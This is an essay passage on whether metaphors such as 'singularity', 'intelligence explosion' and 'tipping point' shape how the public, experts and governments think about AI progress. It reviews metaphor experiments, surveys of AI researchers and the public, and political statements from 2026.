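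Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people, all students or graduates. They found the expected effect only when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of policy equally and tested for a difference in one direction only. When they included the mixed answers, the difference was not statistically significant.

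A metaphor probably changes some people's answers, but by about four to eight percentage points, much less than the eighteen found in the first experiment. Experiments on other political metaphors have also generally found small effects.

Small effects can still add up. Someone who pictures crime as a beast and therefore reads about prisons will learn more reasons to care about prisons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found that people who had forgotten the word were as likely to give answers that matched it as people who remembered it, so a reader may not know there is anything to correct. But people outside an experiment rarely meet only one image, and someone who reads about both an intelligence explosion and an AI bubble may end up with roughly the same expectations as before.

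### Metaphors for AI

None of the crime experiments tested "singularity", "event horizon" or "take-off", and their results may not apply to these terms. Most adults already have opinions about the police, but many have never thought about recursive self-improvement, so a vivid image might influence their views on it more. But an image works only if people know what it refers to, and people have a much clearer idea of how to deal with a dangerous animal than with a black hole.

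For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and explain their choice. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups, including tool, brain, god, friend and thief.

They then measured how human each image made AI seem, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so calling AI a teacher counts as treating it like a person. By this measure, people's images of AI became 34% more human-like over the period. The images also became 41% warmer, meaning friendlier and more trustworthy.

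Together, the metaphors and these scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. But this doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust or distrust. An illustrator who thinks AI companies have stolen her drawings may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. The change over time could also have come from chatbots getting better at conversation during those months. Cheng and colleagues asked for a metaphor for "how AI works", so their results reflect how people saw the AI they knew more than what they expected it to become.

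*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, and throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is evidence against a common complaint from critics of the singularity, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased software.

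This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to public opinion. A parliament is different because its debating time is limited, so debating superintelligence leaves less time for biased software. The headlines also differed in both their claims and their imagery. A newspaper report that AI might kill everyone gives readers a reason to worry, whether or not it calls the danger an explosion.

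### What researchers and the public expect

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question described Good's idea as a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. The question didn't call the loop an explosion or a singularity, so those words can't have influenced the answers much. The answers predate nearly all the evidence about AI-assisted research from 2025 and 2026.

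The same survey shows how much wording can affect experts' forecasts. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others answered a similar question about every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The forecasts were still 69 years apart, even though neither question contained a metaphor.

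Fisher and Severini argue that experts conduct their disputes about long-term change largely through rules of thumb, metaphors and "folk theories". They cite Hinton, who said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament and that he worried about extinction partly because he was "mildly depressed". Temperament probably explains some of the disagreement, but it explains much less of the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil, which depended on whether AI could keep improving with a fixed supply of chips. People with the same temperament could disagree about that, and an experiment could settle it.

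Pollsters have asked the public more often what it wants than what it expects. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI to be built only once it was proved safe and controllable, or never. Only about 5% wanted companies to develop it as fast as possible. Waiting for proof of safety is easy to agree with, since few people would want an unsafe, uncontrollable machine. The poll is better evidence that Americans are cautious than that they expect superintelligence soon.

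### From science fiction to government

Officials were slower than engineers to adopt this vocabulary. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy often treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while scientists at AI companies pursued it as "an entirely serious goal".

The 2023 statement on extinction reached the United Nations without any of the images in the table, but it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and these comparisons also favour particular policies. Governments control nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections, which work partly because few countries have the materials, so an official who thinks of AI as uranium will want to count computer chips. Governments prepare for pandemics by watching for outbreaks everywhere and responding quickly, so an official who thinks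 of AI as a virus will want incidents reported.

In *AI is Like...* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 such comparisons and argued that metaphors can affect a technology at every stage from its invention to court rulings. This is hard to show in any particular case, because politicians also pick comparisons that suit policies they already want. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention that the number of Americans in prison rose enormously after Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs", but Reagan may have called it a war because he already wanted longer sentences.

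On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could be near a "tipping point" at which it would improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wanted countries to agree that humans must always stay in control. A tipping point is a more useful image for a politician than an event horizon because it suggests both a danger and a chance to prevent it by acting now. It also implies a definite threshold, which Narayanan and More would dispute.

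The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Good had introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" sixty-one years earlier. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

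US President Donald Trump's language about AI changed within three weeks. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". His policy changed much less. In November, he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided the country stayed ahead of China, and then told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

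Burnham and Trump both accepted that very powerful AI deserved a government response, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about regulation. People who share the term "superintelligence" can still disagree about policy, because they can see it as a danger to contain or a prize to win. Jedlička similarly expects competing interpretations of AI to produce rival political camps.

### Telling words from events

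The events of 2026 explain these changes at least as well as the new vocabulary does. On 8 September, according to Klainerman, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused AI companies of risking human extinction by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts received more than 170 million views within days, and politicians began to discuss aggressive federal oversight. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day. If a voter became more worried that week, we can't tell whether Coxon's warning or OpenAI's announcement was the cause.

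Some well-informed people have explained why their expectations changed. Patel brought his forecast forward largely because of what AI had done in mathematics, and Lifland and colleagues brought theirs forward mostly because of METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic. People can be wrong about their own reasons, as the students who credited the crime figures may have been. But these forecasters had known the vocabulary of the singularity for years, and the evidence had changed since they made their earlier forecasts.

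Words may matter more to people who don't follow the evidence. They may also affect how people act on beliefs they have already formed from events. Of two people equally sure that AI is improving quickly, one who thinks of an event horizon may give up on regulation, while one who thinks of a tipping point may write to a member of parliament. Hanson described a similar effect when he complained that the word "unknowable" stopped people from thinking about the future.

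Researchers could separate the influence of the metaphors from that of events with a repeated survey. Each month, they would give new participants the same short account of recent AI progress, with one randomly chosen description: an approaching singularity, an explosion, a take-off or just rapid change. They would then ask how soon AI will exceed people at most work, whether governments can still control it and what governments should do. Differences in answers between versions in the same month would come from the wording. If answers to every version shifted in the same direction after a famous proof or a serious accident, the event would be the likelier cause.

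The survey would need about 1,600 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points, which would be in line with the later crime experiments. At the rate Cheng and colleagues recruited, comparing just two of the images would take more than three months.
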